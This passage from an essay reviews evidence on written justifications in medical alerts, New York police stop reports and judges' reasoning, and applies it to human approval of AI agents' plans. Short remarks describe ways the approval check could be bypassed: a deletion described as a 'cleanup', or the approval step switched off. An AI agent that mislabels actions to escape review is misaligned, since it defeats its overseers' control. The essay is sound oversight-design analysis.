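Persell, Petito and colleagues again used a prompt with the default line in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (2024). They studied 371 clinicians in 60 practices of one Chicago health system over 18 months. The prompt appeared when a clinician ordered a PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer, for a man aged 76 or over, or a urine test without a specific reason for a woman aged 65 or over. Screening men of that age can lead to biopsies and treatment that do more harm than good, and unneeded urine tests can lead to unneeded antibiotics.

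These alerts were blunter than the antibiotic ones. One read "You are ordering a test that no guideline recommends", according to HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests*. The alerts also described the possible harms, and the PSA alert added that most colleagues rarely or never used the test in men that old. Clinicians who went ahead could type a reason under "Testing Justification". If they left it blank, "No justification given" appeared there. The control practices had only a short online course.

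After 18 months, the annual rate of PSA testing in the practices with prompts was 8.7 per 100 men lower than the trend in the control practices would have predicted. By the researchers' adjusted estimates, testing rose by 8.2 per 100 men in the control practices and fell by 0.4 in the practices with prompts. The prompts therefore seem to have prevented an increase rather than broken an existing habit.

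The urine result is harder to interpret. Among women who had a urine test, the share with no specific reason on record fell by 5.5 percentage points more than in the control practices. But a clinician could lower this figure by recording a symptom and ordering the test as before. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that it shows better documentation and not necessarily less testing. They found a reduction of only about 1 per 100 women when they counted all urinalyses, whatever the reason.

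The same thing could easily happen with plan approvals. If a company tracks the share of risky approvals that lack a recorded reason, prompting reviewers for a reason will almost certainly lower that share, even if they approve the same plans. To learn whether reviewers are approving fewer risky plans, the company would have to count all risky approvals, with or without a recorded reason.

The trial included a third alert, about treating diabetes too aggressively in people aged 75 or over. It described the harms and stated reasonable targets but didn't ask for a written reason, and it reduced overtreatment by only 1.4 per 100 patients. The alerts about testing, which did ask for a reason, had larger effects. The effects would probably have differed even without that requirement, because stopping a drug that a patient already takes is a bigger step than not ordering a test.

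The diabetes alert also had a harmful effect. Among patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled, about 0.5 more per 100 went on to have very high levels than the control group's trend predicted. Some doctors may have become more cautious about overtreatment without getting better at telling which patients needed the drugs.

Other studies of plain alerts have had mixed results, so they don't settle how much the social pressure adds. Persell and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Ho and colleagues in which alerts that only stated the recommendations did not significantly reduce unnecessary care. But they also cite a non-randomised study at a Los Angeles veterans' health system in which a simple recommendation did reduce PSA testing.

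The effects differed again once the prompts stopped. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that PSA testing rose over the next year in the practices that had lost their prompts, but not in the control practices. The improvement in urine testing lasted. Clinicians may have got used to recording a symptom, which is an easier habit to keep than refusing a test. The researchers recommend leaving such prompts in place, or showing them less often so doctors don't tire of them.

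### What the doctors wrote

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examines 560 justifications that 50 clinicians typed during three pilot studies in Chicago in 2019. The prompts concerned opioids, risky combinations of drugs in older patients, and PSA and urine tests.

The average justification was 28.7 characters long, slightly longer than "only test servers affected". The shortest had 2 characters and the longest 224. Most of them did one of three things:

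- Some named a diagnosis or symptom. One entry reads "anxiety", and another "5 tabs for acute pain".
- Some gave context, for example that the patient had already tried other treatments or would take the drug only briefly. The most common generic entry was a version of "benefits outweigh risk".
- Some mentioned a conversation with the patient. A few of these described it in detail, while others were as short as "discussed".

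A few justifications fitted none of these groups. One doctor was "covering for" a colleague, which explains who signed the order but not why the patient needed the drug.

Three physicians scored every entry for whether it described an appropriate decision. They disagreed enough on 70% of the entries to need a discussion, and eventually rated 65% of them uncertain. They saw only the text, not the rest of the patient's record, and a reason such as "anxiety" could justify the treatment for one patient but not for another. An "uncertain" rating therefore doesn't mean the treatment was wrong.

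A manager who reads only the reasons on approval forms would be in the same position. To judge the engineer's reason, the manager would have to open the configuration file and do the check that the reason was supposed to show the engineer had already done.

Entries like "benefits outweigh risk" are boilerplate, like the stock reasons on some police forms, and would fit almost any prescription. But a short entry can still be informative. From "Migraine unresponsive to triptans, nsaids", which is about 40 characters long, another doctor can learn which two kinds of drug have already failed. Asking reviewers for a fact that a colleague could verify, such as the name of the file they opened, might produce more informative entries on an approval form than asking for a longer explanation.

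In about a third of the encounters where clinicians went ahead despite an alert, they left the box empty and accepted the default line saying that they had given no justification. They typed a reason after 76% of the opioid alerts but only 21% of the alerts about tests in older patients, although they may have cancelled some of the other orders. The default line evidently doesn't embarrass everyone. Its effect may depend on how likely a colleague is to read it and how much the decision matters, since an unneeded urine test is less alarming than an unneeded opioid.

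The written reasons can still be useful to whoever maintains the prompt. Some entries showed that the alert shouldn't have appeared. For example, the software would not have shown an alert about a urine test if the clinician had recorded the patient's symptoms in the usual place. Other entries revealed common misunderstandings that a better alert could address. The analysis also suggests looking for clinicians who consistently write weak reasons or none. A doctor who repeatedly enters only "anxiety" might warrant a conversation, though a single such entry is little evidence of a problem.

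### Reasons for overriding ordinary alerts

Doctors very often dismiss most kinds of computer alert. *Age-Dependent Hemoglobin A1c Therapeutic Targets Reduce Diabetic Medication Changes in the Elderly* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts in everyday practice. It attributes this mainly to alert fatigue, in which staff who receive many alerts dismiss many of them to save time, without necessarily considering what each one says. The 88.1% override rate for opioid alerts is well within this range, so a guideline, and in some practices a request for a reason, doesn't seem to have made that alert unusually persuasive once it appeared.

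Many ordinary alerts also have a field for reasons. Joglekar and colleagues reviewed the explanations that clinicians gave for overriding alerts when writing one was optional and nobody else would see it. Their review could therefore cover only the clinicians who chose to write. The accountable prompt was meant to fix both problems by making the text visible and marking when it was missing. Yet the justifications in the Chicago pilots were still brief and mostly impossible to judge, so a potential audience of colleagues isn't enough to produce good explanations.

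That may be because few people were likely to read the text. Other clinicians could see it, but the software didn't send it to anyone, and nobody was responsible for replying. A doctor who had typed "discussed" twenty times without hearing from a colleague would have little reason to type more the next time.

Both studies of written reasons recommend reading the overrides soon after introducing an alert and using them to remove unnecessary triggers. People learn to dismiss an alert that is usually wrong. A company could do the same with its approval prompts. If reviewers keep writing that a flagged folder contains only temporary files, the company should either confirm this and stop flagging the folder, or find out why they believe it.

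### Prescriptions that leave no text

The written reasons come only from doctors who went ahead with the prescription, so they leave out any doctor who changed course. That is how a prompt could reduce unnecessary antibiotics even though doctors respond to similar prompts with "anxiety" and "discussed".

In a practice with the written-justification prompt, about 23 of every 100 visits for infections that don't need antibiotics would have ended in a prescription at the start of the antibiotic trial, and about 5 by the end. If the practice had only followed the control group's trend, the final figure would have been about 12. The prompt therefore prevented about 7 prescriptions, and because these were never written, the record contains no justifications for them. An auditor would find at most about five short notes, and their quality wouldn't show whether the prompt had prevented any prescriptions.

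Some of the missing prescriptions were presumably orders that doctors cancelled when the alert appeared. In the opioid trial, however, clinicians dropped only about 12% of their orders after seeing the alert. If antibiotic prescribers cancelled at a similar rate, most of the effect must have come from orders they never began. This is plausible, because the introductory course had told them about the prompt, and anyone who had seen it once knew to expect it. A doctor who would rather not explain an antibiotic for a cold can avoid the prompt by offering something else. Kraemer and colleagues similarly note that their alerts may have deterred some orders before clinicians placed them, which the 88.1% figure doesn't capture.

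Doctors could also have avoided the prompt by changing the diagnosis. An antibiotic looks more reasonable if the doctor records a cold as a sinus infection. A check for this relabelling in the Chicago pilot found no sign of it, but Kraemer and colleagues couldn't test for it in the opioid trial. Relabelling may be a bigger danger with AI agents. If the approval system uses the agent's description to decide which plans need a written reason, a deletion described as a "cleanup" might not trigger the prompt, so the trigger should depend on what the command does.

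Deterrence of this kind works best when rejecting is easy and usually right. For a cold, the guideline already advises against antibiotics, and a patient who goes home without them is normally no worse off. A prompt could work similarly for a few kinds of agent action that a company almost never wants, such as deleting live data without a tested backup. But for most plans, nobody knows in advance whether approval is right, and rejecting a plan can delay useful work.

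Reviewers who had to justify every approval would also write far more justifications than the doctors did. The 50 clinicians in the Chicago pilots typed an average of 11 each over up to 11 months. An engineer who had to justify thirty approvals a day would write more than that in her first morning.

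## New York police stops: checkboxes, written narratives and supervisors who read them

Until March 2013, New York police officers had to note in their logbooks why they had stopped someone in the street, but they did not routinely hand these notes to anyone. This was similar to a doctor typing a reason into a patient's record, where colleagues can see it but the software doesn't send it to anyone. The department then told officers to give their supervisors copies of their notes after every shift, and recorded stops fell almost at once.

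Police in the United States may briefly detain someone only if they have reasonable suspicion that the person has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), so these encounters are called Terry stops. The officer must be able to state specific facts about that person, and a hunch isn't enough. An officer who also suspects that the person is armed may frisk them, which means patting down their clothes for weapons.

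New York officers record each stop on a form. They used to explain their reasons in their own words, but in 2003 the city settled a lawsuit over its stops by agreeing to replace the narrative with checkboxes.

### The reasons officers ticked

In *Following the Script*, Fagan and Geller (2015) analysed more than 4.5 million stops that officers recorded on the new form between 2004 and 2012. The front of the form offered nine reasons, such as "furtive movements", and an "other" box that officers had to explain by hand. The back listed additional circumstances, such as the time of day or a high crime rate in the area. The city and the people suing it had chosen the nine reasons together, drawing on court decisions, so an officer could give a legally respectable reason by ticking one box.

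The average number of boxes officers ticked per stop rose over the years from 3.0 to 3.8, and the share of stops with five or more ticks rose from 16.5% to 29.5%. Officers cited evasive or furtive behaviour, which included changing direction on seeing an officer, in about 40% of stops in 2004 and over 60% in 2011. The use of "other" fell from nearly 30% of stops to just under 20%.

Fagan and Geller argue that the reasons had become scripts. In psychology, a script is a person's stored outline of how a familiar situation goes, which saves them from working it out each time. Scripts were useful to officers because their superiors pressed them for more stops and each stop needed a reason. The annual total passed 685,000 in 2011 even though serious crime had been falling. Officers could learn from each other which reasons nobody questioned, and "furtive movements" was especially convenient because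 it could describe almost anything. When a young man named Alvin Cruz, who secretly recorded his stop in 2010, asked why the officers had stopped him, one replied, "Cause you keep looking back at us."

Fagan and Geller acknowledge that the extra ticks could instead reflect better training. An officer who once ticked only the main reason might have learned to tick everything that applied. The stops themselves may also have changed. If officers met the demand for more stops by stopping people who looked less suspicious, they could have been ticking "furtive movements" honestly, even though it was a weak reason for a stop.

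Counting ticks can't settle this, but Fagan and Geller could check one of the boxes, "high crime area", against reported crime. They sorted the city's police precincts into five groups by crime rate and found that officers ticked the box about as often in the safest fifth as in the most dangerous fifth. The result was similar for much smaller areas, so it doesn't seem that officers in quiet precincts were simply making their stops on the worst blocks. The box's full wording does leave officers some room, because it refers to the type of offence under investigation, and a safe precinct can have a spate of burglaries. But it would be a strange coincidence if such spates made the rates of ticking in the safest and most dangerous precincts so similar.

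Fagan and Geller also tested whether the reasons helped to explain the pattern of stops. They first predicted the number of stops in each precinct from its population, racial composition, poverty, crime and police strength. They then added how often officers there gave each reason. For five of the seven categories of stop they modelled, this raised the share of variation explained by 10 percentage points or less. The increase was much larger for drug and trespassing stops, but the box for drug stops, "actions indicative of engaging in drug transaction", mostly restates the suspected crime. This test is weaker than the one on high-crime areas, because a precinct's averages can't show whether any particular officer's reason was true.

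The evidence that officers used scripts is fairly strong, though better recording may account for some of the extra ticks. This should worry a company that plans to put checkboxes on its approval form. Reviewers will soon learn which boxes get a plan approved, and they could use "the agent's reasoning is sound" as a stock justification, as the police used "furtive movements". A box is more useful if it records a claim that software can test immediately. If the engineer ticks "only test servers affected", the form could check that against the configuration file before accepting it.

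### A memo to all patrol units

In early 2013 the city was about to go on trial in another lawsuit over its stops, *Floyd v. City of New York*. On 4 March the plaintiffs asked the court to put a written narrative back on the form, which they had wanted for ten years and did not expect to get. The next day James Hall, the chief of patrol, sent all patrol unit commanders a memo that gave the plaintiffs something very similar.

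*Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo, 2018) used the memo to study whether officers respond to supervision. Officers already had to write the details of each stop in their activity logs. The memo repeated that rule and left the checkboxes unchanged, but it newly required officers to photocopy those log entries after each shift and give the copies to a supervisor with their stop forms.

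Hall testified that the timing was a coincidence and that he had modelled the memo on an earlier one from part of Queens. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer called it "gamesmanship pure and simple". If the lawyer was right, the memo was a hurried response to the previous day's request. In that case, officers could not have anticipated it and changed their behaviour early, which makes the days before the memo a fairer baseline.

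Mummolo looked at about 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which the officer suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. The hit rate, the share of these stops in which the officer found a weapon, had stayed near 3.5% for years. Most of the weapons were knives, and fewer than 12% of the successful stops turned up a gun. Mummolo chose weapons partly because they are hard to fake, while an officer can more easily invent a furtive movement.

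### Measuring the jump

An interrupted time series compares what happened just after a sudden change with what the earlier trend would have predicted. Mummolo's straight-line version uses this equation:

weapon = *α* + *τ* × memo + *β*₁ × *d* + *β*₂ × memo × *d* + error

For each stop, "weapon" is 1 if the officer found a weapon and 0 if not, "memo" is 1 from 5 March 2013 onwards and 0 before, and *d* is the number of days from the memo. The two *β* terms let the hit rate follow one slope before the memo and another after it. The estimated effect, *τ*, is the gap between the two lines on the day of the memo.

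This approach assumes that nothing else affecting the hit rate changed abruptly on the same day. That is much more plausible with daily figures than with annual ones, where it would be hard to believe because the trial, a ruling against the city and the election of a new mayor also happened in 2013.

The answer still depends on the shape of the trend. The table gives Mummolo's estimates. Figures in brackets are adjusted for factors such as season and day of the week. The hit rates use all eight years, while the daily counts use 100 days on either side of the memo.

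| Trend on each side of the memo | Rise in hit rate, percentage points | Change in weapon stops per day | Change in stops per day that found a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 (3.1) | −108 (−61) | +0.4 (+1.2) |
| Straight line | 3.0 (2.2) | −121 (−56) | −0.3 (+1.9) |
| Quadratic curve | 2.9 (2.0) | −109 (−50) | −1.1 (+0.2) |
| Cubic curve | 1.3 (1.0) | −40 (−31) | +0.7 (+1.4) |

All eight estimates for the hit rate are statistically significant. The largest is the least reliable measure of the memo's effect, because it compares all the years before the memo with all the years after it and so also captures the effects of later events. Even the smallest, one percentage point, is a large change from a base of 3.5%. When Mummolo used only the days close to the memo, the estimates were less precise, but again mostly fell between 1 and 5 points, and none was negative.

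The hit rate rose because officers recorded fewer stops, not because they found more weapons. In the simpler models, the number of weapon stops fell by roughly 110 to 120 a day, or about half that after adjustment. In the most flexible models, the fall could be due to chance. None of the changes in the number of successful stops is statistically significant.

The simplest model suggests that officers mostly gave up stops that were unlikely to find a weapon. If the 108 stops lost each day had been typical, 3.5% of them would have produced a weapon, and officers would have made nearly four fewer finds a day. The model instead estimates a slight rise of 0.4 finds a day, with a margin of error of about 1.6 either way. The models with curved trends are too imprecise to confirm that the lost stops were mostly unproductive ones.

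Weekly homicides did not jump after the memo. Officers found far fewer weapons in later years, but Mummolo can't say whether the memo contributed.

### Writing for a reader

The memo seems to separate the effect of having a reader from the effect of writing, since officers were already supposed to write the notes. In interviews with Mummolo, several officers attributed the change to the reader. One remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now." Another said supervisors used to look at the notes only after a complaint or when a case went to court, but were now "trying to find a reason to penalize us". A third said officers needed to protect themselves.

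Mummolo interviewed only six officers, about two years after the memo, and they did not all agree. But their account fits the timing. Officers handed in their notes at the end of a shift. If their behaviour changed on the first day, as the estimates suggest, they were reacting to the expectation that supervisors would read the notes, since supervisors had not yet read much.

This case doesn't fully separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of having a supervisor read them. The plaintiffs in *Floyd* said that audits of the logbooks had shown officers frequently leaving out the details of stops, so the memo may have made those officers write down their reasons for the first time. It also gave all officers extra photocopying, which might have deterred them from making stops, just as a text box deters a busy doctor. The interviews favour fear of scrutiny over either explanation,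 but a firm answer would need an experiment in which all officers wrote the same notes and supervisors read them only in some precincts.

The officers' remarks also suggest caution more than deeper thought. They knew, or believed they knew, that their new readers wanted fewer stops that could embarrass the department. Tetlock's work predicts that people who know what their audience wants will provide it. Here, that happened to mean stopping fewer people, while finding a weapon still brought an officer prestige. If the supervisors had been collecting the notes to see who was making too few stops, the same rule might have led to more stops.

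The rule also favoured caution because police had to write a justification for stopping someone but not for letting them walk past. A rule for reviewers would favour caution only if it required them to justify approvals but not rejections.

### Fewer stops and better stops

A higher hit rate doesn't prove that anyone's judgment improved. Suppose an officer would normally stop 100 people. Fifty look suspicious and each have a 6% chance of carrying a weapon, while the other 50 look less suspicious and each have a 1% chance. The officer can expect to find 3.5 weapons, a hit rate of 3.5%. If anything makes stops more burdensome, the officer can drop the less suspicious half. The expected hit rate then rises to 6% and the expected number of weapons found falls to 3, although the officer is no better at recognising who is armed.

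The same pattern has appeared without a new rule about written reasons. *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* (Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke, 2023) studies two shocks in 2020, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd. Stops and frisks fell sharply, and hit rates generally rose. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including changes in crime and in the number of people on the streets. The risk of infection and public hostility apparently gave officers a reason to save their stops for stronger suspicions, as Hall's memo had.

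*Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) compared 2019 with 2023 in a larger set of American cities. As frisks became rarer, a larger share of them found a gun, but in many cities the share that found any kind of contraband, most often drugs, hardly changed. This makes sense if officers frisk the people they think are most likely to be armed, the only lawful ground for a frisk, and find drugs more or less by accident. More people probably carried guns by 2023, which would also have raised the share of frisks that found one, so the comparison can't show that the fall in frisks caused the rise.

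Making fewer stops was evidently not enough to raise the hit rate, which is Mummolo's best reply to the objection that the memo's content may not have mattered. Weapon stops also fell sharply in 2012, possibly because supervisors facing public criticism had stopped demanding so many, but the hit rate stayed about the same.

The two findings are compatible if it matters why the number of stops fell. An officer whose sergeant no longer asks for numbers can make fewer stops, but has no particular reason to drop the weakest first. After the memo, however, each weak stop carried its own risk, because a supervisor might ask about it. Each stop also became more burdensome in 2020. On this reading, the written note was one of several ways to make each doubtful decision harder or riskier for the person making it, and a company might get a similar result by telling reviewers that a colleague will question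 them about a random sample of their approvals.

It remains unclear whether officers also became better at judging whom to stop, because the police have no record of how many armed people officers let walk past. Someone would need that number to find out, just as the manager of the reviewer with 100 plans needs to know how many approved plans were flawed.

### Unequal gains

From 2008 through 2012, roughly 90% of the people New York officers stopped were not white, although more than 40% of the city's residents were white. Officers' hit rates also differed by race, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that police stopped Black and Hispanic people on weaker grounds.

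Mummolo found no evidence that the memo closed this gap. Over the full eight years, the hit rate seems to have improved more for white suspects, in neighbourhoods with more white residents and in precincts with less crime. The estimates from the days around the memo are too imprecise to confirm any of these differences. Abrams and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether racial disparities changed in 2020.

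Hit rates are also an awkward measure of bias. Abrams and Goonetilleke explain that bias affects how suspicious someone must seem before an officer stops them, while a hit rate averages over everyone the officer stops. If one group includes a few people with an obvious weapon, its hit rate will look high even when officers stop the rest of the group on almost no suspicion.

A supervisor who only reads the notes one at a time could easily miss such a disparity, because each note might seem reasonable alone. Finding it requires comparing decisions across groups. Similarly, a rule about written reasons might make a company's reviewers stricter with one team's agents but not with another's, even as the overall figures improve.

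### Checks for false reports

Since officers filled in the forms themselves, they could have raised the hit rate by changing what they reported. After failing to find a weapon, an officer might have written that the suspected crime was something else. Mummolo looked for three signs of this:

- Stops for other suspected crimes should have become more common, but they fell too.
- Those stops should have produced weapons less often, because the relabelled failures would have joined them. Their hit rate barely moved.
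- They should have begun to resemble weapon stops in other recorded details, such as the suspect's age and the type of location. They did not.

Together these make relabelling unlikely. The possibility that officers stopped filing forms for some of their failed stops is harder to rule out. That would produce the table's pattern of fewer recorded stops, a steady number of finds and a higher hit rate. If officers had hidden 22% of weapon stops, all of them failures, the hit rate would have risen from 3.5% to about 4.5% even if they stopped people exactly as before.

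Mummolo gives two reasons to doubt that officers were hiding unsuccessful stops. First, officers had more to fear from getting caught hiding a stop than from reporting an unsuccessful one, especially in a city full of cameras. Second, the results were nearly identical among officers in uniform, who made about 70% of the stops. The officers Mummolo interviewed thought uniformed colleagues were less likely to hide a stop, because the person they stopped could identify them in a complaint.

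### Stops that nobody recorded

The city lost the *Floyd* case in August 2013, and the court appointed an independent monitor to oversee reforms. The monitor's later reports make Mummolo's first argument less reassuring. Brooklyn Eagle's *Monitor* (2021) quotes the first monitor, Peter Zimroth, on "substantial evidence" that many officers had not reported all their stops between 2016 and 2019. Zimroth warned that the missing stops might undermine statistical studies of racial disparities based on these records.

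Once officers wore body cameras, auditors could compare the forms with what had happened. For ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), retired judges watched footage from 2022. Officers had filed no stop report for 23% of the people they stopped, even in encounters they had labelled as stops.

Mummolo's result would be wrong only if the share of hidden stops jumped on 5 March 2013, and none of this shows that it did. Many of the hidden stops took place before body cameras could have caught them. But the audits show that many officers left stops unrecorded even when they were wearing a camera, so fear of discovery is a weaker safeguard than Mummolo assumed.

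Officers can also avoid a stop report by classifying the encounter as something less than a stop. New York law distinguishes three levels of encounter short of an arrest. At Level 1, an officer asks for information and needs no suspicion of a crime. At Level 2, the officer can ask accusatory questions, but the person is free to leave. Only Level 3 is a Terry stop, which requires reasonable suspicion. Since July 2024, the department has had to report encounters at all three levels. The Legal Defense Fund's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* finds that officers recorded 98% of them as Level 1.

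Most of those labels may be correct, since officers routinely ask people for information. The retired judges found unreported stops in only 3% of the encounters that officers had labelled low-level. However, there are so many low-level encounters that even a small error rate can mean many unreported stops.

The latest estimate comes from a corrected report of October 2026, which the NYPD Monitor summarises on its website. In an audit of 2025 footage, officers had filed no report for 26% of the stops. The auditors had watched a fixed number of videos from each category, so their sample did not reflect how common each kind of encounter was. After they reweighted it to match the whole city, the unreported share fell to 18%, or over 5,500 stops in the year. The same method gives 40% for 2022, so reporting has improved a good deal.

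### Supervisors who approve almost everything

Hall's memo gave officers a reader, but a reader has an effect only as long as people expect objections. In the 2022 footage, the judges found that supervisors very rarely identified an unconstitutional stop, so officers didn't learn promptly that they had done something wrong. According to Hoodline (2026), a local news site, supervisors judged 99% of stops in the first half of 2025 to be lawful, while the monitor's auditors put the figure at 89%. This means that for every 100 stops, supervisors missed at least ten of the 11 that the auditors objected to.

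The supervisors' reviews had become a form of shallow approval. An officer who expected close review in 2013 would have learned by 2025 not to expect it. This may be why NYPD Monitor (2025) wants the department to discipline both officers and supervisors who consistently fail to follow the law, and describes the department's usual remedy of more training as ineffective. NYPD Monitor (2026) supports that view of training. It found that the department's specialised units, which look for violent crime, complied with the law significantly less often than ordinary patrol officers, despite being highly trained.

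The current monitor, Mylan Denerstein, told the court in the *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (NYPD Monitor, 2026) that after twelve years the department had still not reached substantial compliance. She listed a lack of meaningful accountability among the main causes. The number of stops has nevertheless fallen, from over 680,000 in 2011 to under 30,000 in 2025, according to a police spokesperson quoted in *NYPD specialized units keep making unconstitutional stops* (Chaffers, 2026). Even counting unreported stops, officers now detain far fewer people. The lawsuit, new political leadership and public pressure all contributed to the fall, so the share due to the written notes is unknown.

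A company could run into both problems with agents. The engineer's supervisor might receive thirty written reasons a day and approve them all without really reading them. To prevent this, the company could add a few bad approvals to the ones the supervisor reviews and count how many the supervisor questions.

Reviewers could also avoid the rule by classifying a deletion as routine maintenance or by switching off the approval step, as Grigorev had done. These cases leave no written reasons for auditors to read, so auditors need a record that exists regardless of what the reviewer writes. For the police this is camera footage, and for an agent it could be an automatic log of every command it runs. As in New York, auditors would have to sample commands marked as routine as well as those marked as risky, then weight the results by how common each kind is.

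## Judges who write their reasons before they decide

Judges can write their reasons before they rule, while a New York police officer fills in a stop form after the stop, when writing can no longer change what happened. Some judges say they have settled on a ruling and then found they could not justify it on paper. Experiments with serving judges in China and Sweden have tested whether writing first leads to fairer decisions.

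### Why courts ask for reasons

In *R. v. R.E.M.* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada listed three main functions of a trial judge's reasons. The reasons explain the decision to the parties, make the court accountable to the public and allow an appeal court to review the decision. All three functions serve people who read the reasons after the ruling.

In a passage quoted by the Legal Action Group, the English Court of Appeal held that the losing party needs to know why they lost and whether they can appeal, and that having to give reasons also "concentrates the mind" of the judge. Lord Justice Elias made the point about concentrating the mind for administrative bodies too, in a 2017 case quoted by the barristers' chambers 11KBW.

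Only this last purpose is directly about deciding carefully. Even if the judge thinks of the reasons after choosing the outcome, the parties can still learn why they lost, and an appeal court can still check the law.

Courts do reject blatant boilerplate. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sheppard* (2002), the trial judge had explained a man's conviction over stolen windows in a single sentence, which mentioned the testimony, the burden of proof and the witnesses' credibility but none of the difficult issues. The Supreme Court agreed with the court below that nobody could review such a decision, and the man got a new trial. But the standard is fairly forgiving. In *R.E.M.*, the Supreme Court restored two convictions that a lower court had overturned partly because the judge had not mentioned some of the accused's evidence. The reasons were sufficient because, read with the trial record,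 they showed that the judge had dealt with the central issues. An appeal court may therefore miss a careless decision if the judge explains it well.

Appeal courts also use stock wording. *Downright Indifference* (2020) looks at one week of rulings by a US federal appeals court on appeals by people without lawyers. In 48 of 69 rulings, the court simply found "no error" or adopted the lower court's reasons. Many of these appeals may have been hopeless, but a reader can't tell from the rulings which ones the court examined.

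Lawyers who believe that writing improves decisions often mention rulings that "won't write", meaning that the judge can't justify them on paper. The American judge Richard Posner observed that reasoning which seems sound in the head can look "half-baked when written down". This is plausible, but the evidence comes from judges' recollections, and a judge is more likely to remember a ruling that changed during the writing than the many that didn't.

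### A robbery victim and a bribe

The legal scholar Zhuang Liu tested the idea on serving Chinese judges in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018). Liu's earlier dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), describes the experiments in detail.

The participants were 145 judges from Zhejiang province who were attending short training courses. They read about a case in which three men attacked Ms Long's car at dawn and stole a handbag containing 80,360 yuan. When the men fled on a motorcycle, she chased them in the car and knocked them down, and one died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence, which meant acquitting her, or excessive self-defence, which meant convicting her of manslaughter. They also chose a sentence.

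Half of the judges also read that Long was a government official and that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, which had no bearing on self-defence and only made her less likeable.

Liu also varied what the judges did before deciding. Some went straight to the verdict. Others first wrote down legal and factual reasons that might justify each of the two verdicts. The rest had to wait one minute with the case on the screen and could reread it.

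| Before the verdict | Average sentence if the money was a bribe (years) | Average sentence otherwise (years) | Difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons for both verdicts | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Waited one minute | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The bribe added 1.3 years to Long's sentence among judges who decided directly, but only about a third of a year among those who wrote their reasons first. Judges who didn't know about the bribe gave similar sentences whatever they did beforehand, so writing didn't just make everyone more lenient. In terms of the reviewer with 100 plans, this looks more like better judgment than a general shift in caution.

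The evidence is weak, though, because each combination had only 20 to 27 judges. The estimated reduction of about one year in the bribe's effect misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The true figure could plausibly range from a two-year reduction to a very slight increase. The verdicts are even less clear. Judges who decided directly convicted Long 71% of the time if they knew about the bribe and 56% if they didn't, and even that difference could be due to chance.

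Liu also checked whether writing makes judges disregard facts they should use. In a second case, a restaurant waiter whose wages were three months late had stolen 23,172 yuan from sleeping co-workers. Half the judges read that he had recently left prison after a conviction for theft, which under Chinese law calls for a longer sentence. The earlier conviction added roughly a year to his sentence whether the judges decided directly, wrote their reasons first or waited, so those who wrote reasons still took it into account.

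Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students, by contrast, found meaning even in useless facts, perhaps because nobody had told them which facts counted. Judges know which facts the law allows them to use, and a judge who must write a legal reason for convicting Long will find it hard to include the bribe. Written reasons may therefore help an engineer more if her company has told her what makes a deletion unsafe.

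### What a one-minute wait can do

Waiting a minute reduced the effect of the bribe about as much as writing did. Liu takes this as preliminary evidence that writing works by making judges deliberate. If so, a company might get the same benefit, without the boilerplate, from a timer on the approval screen.

However, the experiment is too small to show that waiting and writing are equally good. The margins of error allow either to be better than the other by about a year of Long's sentence, which is most of the original bias. Their effects on verdicts may also differ. The bribe still raised the conviction rate by 14 percentage points among judges who waited, but made almost no difference among those who wrote.

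Extra time can't be the whole explanation either. Judges who decided directly had no time limit and took almost three and a half minutes on average. Those who had to wait a minute took only 78 seconds longer, including that minute. Perhaps the interruption made them suspect that the case was harder than it looked, or they used the minute to rehearse the arguments they would have written.

Both writing and waiting made judges less confident in their decisions. Confidence averaged 72% among those who decided directly, 64% among those who wrote and 66% among those who waited. Liu suggests that the judges had begun to doubt their first instinct. The writers may also have been less confident because they had just set out the case for the verdict they rejected. In the theft case, where Liu asked only for reasons supporting the sentence they intended to give, the writers were slightly more confident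 than judges who decided directly. Setting out the opposing case can't explain why waiting also reduced confidence in Long's case, so both explanations may be partly right.

A more basic weakness of a timer is that it doesn't make someone reviewing an agent's plan look up missing information. The judges had everything they needed on the screen and were hindered by an extra fact, whereas the engineer needs a fact she hasn't looked up. If she spends the minute rereading the agent's message, she still won't know which servers are in the configuration file.

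### The same reasons in a different order

Another experiment in Liu's dissertation can show whether the order of writing and deciding matters, because every judge wrote reasons and only the order varied. In the experiment with Long's case, the judges who decided directly wrote no reasons, so the effect of the order can't be separated from the effect of writing reasons.

In this case, a poor man was rushing his pregnant wife, whose waters had broken, to hospital on a motorcycle when he accidentally hit someone. The victim spent 56 days in hospital and lost a large income. The law required full compensation, but a judge might want to reduce it out of sympathy for the man. Of the judges who wrote their reasons before giving a verdict, 65% (24 of 37) ordered full compensation, compared with 32% (14 of 44) of those who gave their verdict first. The judges who wrote first also awarded about 45,000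 yuan more on average.

This effect is much larger and clearer than the one in Long's case. But it comes from a single story, and the judges had signed up for a course in academic writing, so they may have been unusually comfortable writing arguments. It is still the most direct evidence that the effect of writing reasons depends on when people write them.

Judges who decided first were also more confident than those who wrote first, at 69% against 56%. Liu thinks they convinced themselves while defending a verdict they had already given. The experiment had no group that wrote nothing, so it can't rule out that writing first made the other judges more doubtful instead.

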